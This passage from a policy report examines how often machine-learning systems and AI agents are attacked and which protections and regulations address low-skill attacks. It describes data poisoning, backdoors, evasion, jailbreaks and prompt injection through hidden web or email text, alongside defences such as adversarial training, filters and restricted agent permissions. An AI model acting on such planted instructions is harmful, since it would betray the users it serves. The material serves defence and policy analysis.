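*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), another interview study, did find semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, then put the question to a larger group. Of the 139 practitioners who answered their anonymous questionnaire, 24 (17.3%) had seen somebody get around an AI system at work. The descriptions were less clear:

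| What the practitioner described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

Two of the five attacks on machine learning were image-recognition errors by self-driving vehicles, and the practitioners who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, users spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In the fourth, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This is data poisoning at level 0, although insiders did it. The practitioner who reported the fifth said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs.

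Five of 139 is 3.6%. This is not a yearly rate, because the question covered a practitioner's whole experience. The team also recruited people through personal contacts and online groups, not at random. The figure may also miss simple attacks that people don't think of as attacks. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, one participant mentioned users who tested comments to learn what triggered a spam filter and then told others how to avoid it.

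None of these surveys recorded financial losses. Opinion surveys, such as the one of 111 national-security workers, rank threats but don't count attacks.

### Why the count could be wrong in either direction

Attacks on models are easy to mistake for ordinary errors, and attacks on agents can be even harder to recognise. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the text used to mislead an agent may exist only while the agent is working. Unless the operator keeps a full log, investigators who find a strange payment may be unable to find the text that caused it.

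Companies that do notice an attack may also choose not to report it, partly because a report could expose trade secrets. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws and found that most rely on published news articles rather than on reports from the organisations involved. EU law will require some reporting, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the duty to report incidents in high-risk systems depends on harm, so a company may not have to report a hijacked agent if the attacker is stopped before doing damage.

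If organisations noticed one attack in five, and one in ten of those became public, there would be 50 attacks for every public case. Nobody has measured either fraction, so the true ratio could be far higher or lower.

Other biases inflate the record. The invented hot-dog champion and the one-dollar SUV made good stories, though nobody lost anything. Security companies publicise demonstrations because they sell protection. Some apparent attacks, such as the vehicle errors in Grosse's survey, may be accidents. Incidents can also be misclassified. According to its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, MIT sorts the AI Incident Database's reports with language models instead of by hand, and Bieringer and colleagues found ChatGPT of limited use for a similar task.

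These biases probably don't cancel out. Small frauds are easy to miss, but a bank that lost $50 million would have to explain the loss to auditors, insurers and perhaps a court. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against frequent huge losses than against frequent small ones.

### The case for worrying less

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust models, which developers train to resist adversarial examples. These models can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power to train, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which a company has to deal with even if nobody attacks it.

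Their reasoning can be put as a calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of an error caused by an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. Leaving training costs aside, the robust model is worth having only if z is less than

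r × p × A ÷ (1 − p + r × p)

In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and all errors are equally harmful (r = 1). A robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it does more harm than good if it is less than 94.05% accurate. The assumed attack rate is high, since few companies could expect one input in 100 to be malicious.

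If each successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 48 points, and almost any robust model would be worthwhile. But the limit falls back to 0.94 points if only one input in 10,000 is an attack. The calculation therefore depends on the frequency and cost of attacks, and the records show neither. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and filled in their own table of risks by judgement.

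Attackers usually have easier options than attacking the model itself. An intruder who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of altering the scan, and a malware author can disguise a file with a common packing program. Even people who target AI developers use ordinary methods. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes how, in late 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The package stole usernames and files from the computers of people who installed it, and its maker didn't need to know anything about how models fail.

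Ordinary safeguards are often cheaper too. For the Shanghai case, Raff and colleagues suggest requiring people to register in person, which would have helped more than a better face-recognition model. This is good advice, but it also shows that an organisation can gain little from a robust model and still face a serious risk from simple attacks.

In the conference version of their paper, Raff and colleagues stress that their risk ratings describe an average company, not every target. They think governments, banks, and companies whose models other businesses build on should take attacks on models seriously. They also expect these attacks to eventually become the easiest option for attackers, as companies close off the others.

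### How open are real systems?

Outsiders can't attack a model if they can't reach it or its data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners on how often the conditions for six much-studied attacks exist in practice. The table splits evasion into two forms.

| Attack | What an outsider must be able to reach | Share of systems |
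|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the finished model's inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The model itself and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (learning general facts about the training data) | The model's weights | 4.8% |

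All six attacks were possible against some systems, but academic papers often assumed more access than outsiders had. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker changed 10% to 30% of the training data, while fewer than 11% of practitioners took that much of their data from public sources. In eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion, the attack needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Most systems allowed no outside queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

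Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents are on record. This explanation is convincing for backdoors and white-box attacks, but less so for black-box evasion, since more than a third of systems were open to it. Even where a limit of 100 queries stops a program that needs 500, a spammer can still get through on the tenth try.

The figures for poisoning may also understate the risk. About 42% of the practitioners whose training data was closed to outsiders had still collected some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have planted material beforehand. The answers are self-reported, so they cover only the access routes that practitioners know about.

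The survey provides little evidence about today's chatbots and agents because it ended in July 2023 and the team didn't send it to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

### Agents that can spend money

Sceptics base much of their case on older systems that could only classify inputs or write text, whereas agents can also take actions. The Chevrolet dealer could refuse to honour its chatbot's offer, but the Grok-linked trading bot could move money by itself.

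Besides the incidents in Atherton's list, the security project OWASP has collected 46 incidents involving agents. These cases support the reply that an agent's permissions can turn a simple trick into a real loss.

The claim that such losses will become common is still a forecast. Pustozerova and colleagues, who argue for better reporting on agents, themselves write that there are "relatively few documented operational incidents" in AI security and that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper, more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. The web measurements also show little sign of widespread theft so far.

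### When nobody is looking

A shortage of reports means little if organisations can't recognise an attack. The evidence for this reply is the most direct, although it is dated. Only five of the 28 organisations in Microsoft's interviews had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and their security staff mostly couldn't detect or respond to one. Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure, and one dismissed the subject as something that "looks futuristic".

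In the 2022 survey, nine of the 24 people who had seen an AI system circumvented couldn't or wouldn't describe what had happened. Companies may have become better at identifying attacks since then, because prompt injection and jailbreaks are now widely known. But an employee who has heard of prompt injection can still miss an instruction hidden in white text.

Poor detection weakens the sceptics' evidence, but it isn't evidence that attacks are frequent. A company that can't detect attacks will record none whether or not they happen. Random checks are one way to find out. If a company carefully examined 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and found no sign of tampering, it could be fairly confident that attackers had affected fewer than about 0.3% of its decisions. Raff and colleagues recommend this kind of audit for every organisation, partly because it would replace guesses about p with a measurement.

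### What happens once a recipe is public

Raff and colleagues expect few attacks partly because attacks take effort, but people who copy an existing attack avoid most of that effort. There is good evidence that such copying happens. People have reused jailbreaks from forums, templates for hidden web text and ready-made tools for planting recommendations.

It is much less clear that copying leads to serious harm. None of these examples includes a measured loss, and developers can block a recipe once it circulates, as BlackBerry set out to do with the Cylance trick.

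Attackers may keep a profitable method secret for longer than a prank, so it could cause losses for some time before anyone else copied it. The prediction that easily copied attacks will cause widespread harm would be much better supported if the incident databases began to list several unconnected victims of the same method.

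## Which protections stop an unskilled attacker, and what do the rules require?

The most useful protections against unskilled attackers are often simple, such as blocking tricks that are already public, limiting how often someone can try, and restricting what an AI system can do by itself. An expert can get around some of these, but someone who can only copy a trick may have nothing else to try. The EU's security duties for high-risk AI don't start until December 2027, and the main British and American documents are voluntary guidance or drafts.

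### Training on attacks

Developers can collect known attacks, pair each one with the right response and add the pairs to a model's training data. A classifier trains on altered pictures with correct labels, a chatbot on jailbreaks followed by refusals, and an agent on pages with hidden instructions followed by responses that ignore them.

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google defends the Gemini assistant in its email and document software against these attacks. Google looks for new attacks using its own testers, automated tools and paid outside researchers, and collects others that people publish online. It reproduces each attack and generates variants of it. It trains its defences on some of the variants and uses the rest to test whether the defences work on attacks they weren't trained on.

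This method is well suited to stopping level 1 attackers, because the recipes they copy are the easiest for developers to collect. Testing on held-back variants also covers small changes in wording, which may be the only changes these attackers can make, but it is a poor test of resistance to attacks based on new ideas.

Gavish writes that training made Gemini "significantly more adept" at ignoring planted instructions, but gives no success rates. Anthropic reports that, without added safeguards, 7.03% of expert attempts in coding tests succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. The two models probably differ in other ways, so training on attacks may not explain the whole improvement.

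Robust image models take far more computing power to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Their protection can also be narrow. Lohn points out that a defence against attacks that limit the average change per pixel may fail against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. This matters little when the attacker simply wears a wig and doesn't calculate changes to pixels, but the developer still has to think of including wigs in the training data. In RAND's simulated radar test, retraining almost completely cancelled the effect of corner reflectors, which suggests that training can work against a crude trick.

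### Filters

A filter is a separate program that checks a model's input or output. The simplest filters search for fixed wording, and others use a second model to judge the text. An input filter has to recognise an attack however the attacker phrases it, while an output filter can look for dangerous content in the answer, although an attacker may ask the model to disguise that content.

Protections around a model can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. In Anthropic's browser tests, 29.7% of attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded with the safeguards off and none with them on. The testers were professionals, so an amateur would probably have done no better. But the safeguards were tested together, so filters may account for only part of the reduction.

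The main drawback of filters is that they also block honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 attacks and block about 5,000 honest requests, or about 53 for every attack it stopped. A company might accept this for questions about biological weapons but not for every conversation, which helps explain why the strongest filters cover only a few subjects.

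Simple word searches can be even less accurate. When Khodayari and colleagues searched for typical injection phrases, more than half of the matches were harmless. An email filter that used the same phrases might delete a security newsletter.

### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

A programmer can usually fix a software bug by correcting particular lines of code and sending out an update. Musser and colleagues explain that a model's flaws come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method, so there may be no faulty line to correct. The developer may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive and can make it worse at ordinary tasks. Nobody can test every possible input to confirm that the flaw is gone. If a company has adapted a model separately for many devices, a fix for one version may fail on another.

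Most machine-learning libraries shrink pictures by a default method that leaves models open to evasion. Safer methods exist, but a model trained on pictures resized one way can't easily switch to another without substantial retraining. The developer therefore has to choose the safer method before training starts.

Lohn compares model flaws to faults in hardware and adds that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it. Companies may therefore keep using a model they know is flawed and try to limit the damage.

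### Why blocking one recipe still helps

Blocking a known attack, which Gavish calls a "point fix", leaves the underlying flaw in place, but it is quick. Google, for example, can remove text that matches a known attack by changing a setting, without waiting to retrain a model.

Blocking a published jailbreak stops everyone who pastes in the original wording, though an expert could soon reword it and an amateur might get a chatbot to do so. If 1,000 people copy the jailbreak and only 50 can adapt it, the block stops the other 950 until somebody publishes a new version.

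This also affects how researchers should report flaws. In ordinary software, a researcher can tell the company privately, wait for a patch and then publish. Private reporting can help even if a flaw can't be patched, because the company can block a particular recipe before copyists find it. Comiter therefore oversimplifies in arguing that the usual conflict between reporting a flaw and keeping it secret disappears if nobody can patch it, a claim made in a discussion of whether governments should use attacks on AI as weapons. Google pays outside researchers who report new prompt injections, which gives them a reason to go to the company first.

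### Limits on tries and account bans

Limiting how many times an attacker can try makes repeated attempts less effective. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, stopping attackers after ten tries instead of a hundred would have cut their success rate from 63% to 33.6%. A limit doesn't stop a copied attack that works on the first try.

To limit attempts, the operator also has to know that they come from one person. A bank can count failed face checks on an account. But someone who plants text on a web page gets a new attempt whenever another person's AI agent opens the page, so limits on those people's accounts would not stop the attacker.

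An operator can also look for suspicious patterns. Comiter describes a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. The user may be looking for a version that gets through, or may be a developer testing new software. A strict limit would stop both. Lohn adds that a company paid for each use of its model loses money by restricting use.

Account bans make failed tries more expensive. If each try has a 1% chance of success and a company closes an account after five failures, about one account in 20 would produce a success before it closed. At $10 per new account, an attacker would spend about $200 per success. This might put off a curious amateur, but not a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars. The cost falls if accounts are free, and rises if the company checks each user's identity, which honest users may dislike. Companies also need staff to handle appeals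 from people they ban by mistake.

Like filters, neither protection works on an open-weight model that the attacker runs at home.

### Checks before an action

An independent check compares the model's answer with information that the attacker hasn't altered. Lohn recommends building such checks into the system around a model. For example, a map and laser can stop a car even after it misreads a sign. Someone who has copied a sticker design would then have to defeat those checks as well.

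Checking a site against a second source can work well, but the second source has to be good. In Zscaler's test of a fake cryptocurrency site, no model accepted the fake when the real site was available for comparison, but GPT-5.4 accepted it when it could compare it only with other web pages.

A person can also provide the check. Google's assistant asks users to confirm some actions, which can stop a planted instruction if the user reads the request carefully. Confirming actions takes time and attention. Suppose an agent asks for approval ten times a day and one request in 1,000 is malicious. The user would see a malicious request about once every 100 days, and might have stopped reading the requests by then. Each request would be easier to notice if the agent asked only about payments, deletions and messages to strangers.

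Some level 0 tricks would pass any check of this kind. If an activist puts a cone on a driverless taxi, every sensor may correctly report a cone. The operator needs a quick way to remove the cone or a rule that lets the car pull over safely. Combining sensors also raises more false alarms if the system reacts to any one of them.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Narrow permissions limit the harm even when an attack on the model succeeds. Rescorla advises treating the model inside an agent as if it were malicious and asking how much damage it could do with its tools. Limiting permissions makes an attacker's skill much less important, because an agent with no access to a bank card can't make a payment, however clever the planted text is.

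Withholding any means of payment would have kept the four models from paying Zscaler's fake Python site. A spending limit would have been less reliable, since the price was only $3.

Restricting a system makes it less useful, as the official who complained about the Pentagon's restricted chatbot found. Rescorla notes that every tool makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous.

A related approach keeps untrusted text apart from the power to act. For example, a user might ask an agent to put a meeting from an email into a calendar:

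1. One model reads the user's request and decides that the task needs a date, a time and the calendar tool.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only a date and a time.
3. Ordinary software checks that the answer really is a date and a time, then passes it to the calendar.

A hidden instruction to forward the user's messages would fail because the model that reads it can't send anything and its answer can't contain an instruction, though the attacker could still supply the wrong date.

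The separation also blocks some legitimate requests. If a colleague's email asks the user to send a file to Alice, the agent can't act on that request directly. Google uses a more flexible version, with rules on which tools an agent may use one after another. Such a rule could prevent an agent from sending a message right after it reads an outside document.

Rescorla points out that designs like these prevent harmful actions but not biased answers. If an author hides an instruction to praise a research paper, the attack needs no tools, because the author wants only a favorable review. The same applies to hidden text in job applications. An employer could convert each document to an image and read only the visible text, or have someone check a sample of the results, but both take extra work.

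### What policy researchers proposed

In 2019 Comiter proposed "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules that companies follow to protect card payments. They would be compulsory for government systems and for high-risk private uses such as self-driving cars, and optional elsewhere. Before building a system, an organisation would carry out a suitability test with five questions:

- How much value would the AI system add?
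- How easily could somebody attack it?
- How much damage would an attack do?
- What would be lost by not using AI?
- Are there alternatives?

The answers could lead an organisation to use AI fully, use it with human supervision or not use it at all. Comiter applies the test to a social network's filter for extremist content. At worst, an attack could make the filter useless, which would leave the network no worse off than if it had no filter. There are also too many posts for people to check by themselves. The network should therefore use the filter and have staff check samples of what gets through.

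The second question should identify low-skill attacks, but Comiter judges ease mainly by whether an attacker could get or imitate the training data. By that measure, a face-recognition system with secret training data could look secure even if a wig fooled it. Comiter also advises encrypting data and models, which would make it harder for experts to develop new attacks but wouldn't stop anyone from using tape, a cone or a typed sentence.

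Comiter's advice on responding to attacks is more useful against unskilled people, because it doesn't depend on how the attack works. Comiter recommends that organisations plan for the most likely attacks and keep a list of systems that share data or models, so that when one is attacked, they can tell which others are at risk. Police should learn to treat graffiti on a road sign as a possible attack and respond to it faster than to a broken traffic light, because human drivers can usually cope with a broken light but a driverless car may drive straight past a sign it can't recognise. Comiter also cites Facebook's response to the video of the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. Facebook's software automatically blocked 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads, and the company needed other methods to remove the remaining 300,000.

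The proposal has drawbacks. Comiter acknowledges that keeping data and models secret makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a system is fair, and suggests that trusted auditors could examine it privately. Small companies may also struggle with rules written for large ones.

Musser and colleagues report that participants in the 2022 workshop held by CSET and Stanford were more cautious and didn't want a comprehensive new law on flaws in AI systems, because they thought the legal questions were still too poorly understood. The participants also advised against changing anti-hacking law. The main US one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely concerns getting into a computer without permission, which somebody who types a jailbreak into a public chatbot may not have done. But another part covers deliberate damage to a computer, and malicious attacks are probably illegal under other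 laws.

This advice makes particular sense for low-skill attacks, because a broad ban on "AI hacking" could cover harmless jokes, honest research and perhaps even wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. Prosecutors can already bring fraud charges against someone who uses a wig to commit fraud.

The workshop's most practical recommendation was that organisations share information about attacks. Industry and government participants said they lacked a trusted place to do so. Sharing would be especially useful against copied recipes, because one victim's report could help other companies block the same text. It also recommended that governments provide places to test models as well as write standards.

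Progress has been slow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised a meeting on AI incidents in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST's report on the meeting, published in November, still listed information sharing as future work.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU has come closest to Comiter's idea of compulsory security for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the relevant part of the AI Act. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use, and developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to change how they behave by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

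- data poisoning
- tampering with ready-made models used in training
- inputs designed to make a model err
- attacks on confidential information
- flaws in the model

Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, much as Lohn recommended. Its wording is also broad enough to cover low-skill attacks, since a wig worn at an identity check or a sentence hidden in a job application is an input designed to make a model err. But the article doesn't specify which attacks a developer must test, how skilled the attacker should be or how many attacks may succeed. A developer could therefore concentrate on computed adversarial examples and never test simple disguises.

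These duties are not yet in force because a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Article 15*, an online edition of the provision, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

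Technical standards could make the requirements more specific. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it meets the matching part of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. Until a cybersecurity standard appears, companies have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and aims to help the people writing the standards.

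The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful ones to carry out adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The testing is meant to find serious, large-scale risks, so a developer could meet the requirement with expert testing and pay little attention to low-skill attacks.

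### British and American guidance

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers risks including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists 13 principles across five stages of a system's life, addressed mainly to developers and the organisations that run the systems. The first is to teach staff about threats to AI. This training could help against simple attacks, because an employee who knows about hidden text is more likely to look for it.

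The code has also led to a European standard, EN 304 223. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the trade association techUK, says that the standard sets minimum security measures and that the government will update the code to match. A companion document on checking whether a product meets the standard was still in development when techUK wrote.

In the United States, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its catalogue of attacks on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, which it calls "Agentic SI Systems" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. It sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. But knowledge of the target is different from skill, since the New Jersey man in the wig and an expert who sends thousands of calculated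 queries may both know nothing about the model's internals.

NIST is also drafting a guide to help organisations manage the security risks of AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. The preliminary draft has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. Low-skill attacks on a model belong in the first part, while a phishing email written by a chatbot belongs in the third. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop about it that month.

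None of these documents is a test that a product can pass or fail, and Article 15 doesn't require one specifically for low-skill attacks. The FIDO Alliance's private certification scheme for face and fingerprint checks comes closer, because it grades attacks by difficulty, starting with those a layman can prepare within a day. A similar test for a chatbot could use jailbreaks copied from public forums, and one for an agent could use hidden text copied from real web pages. Testers would have to keep adding new attacks, but they wouldn't need experts to invent them.
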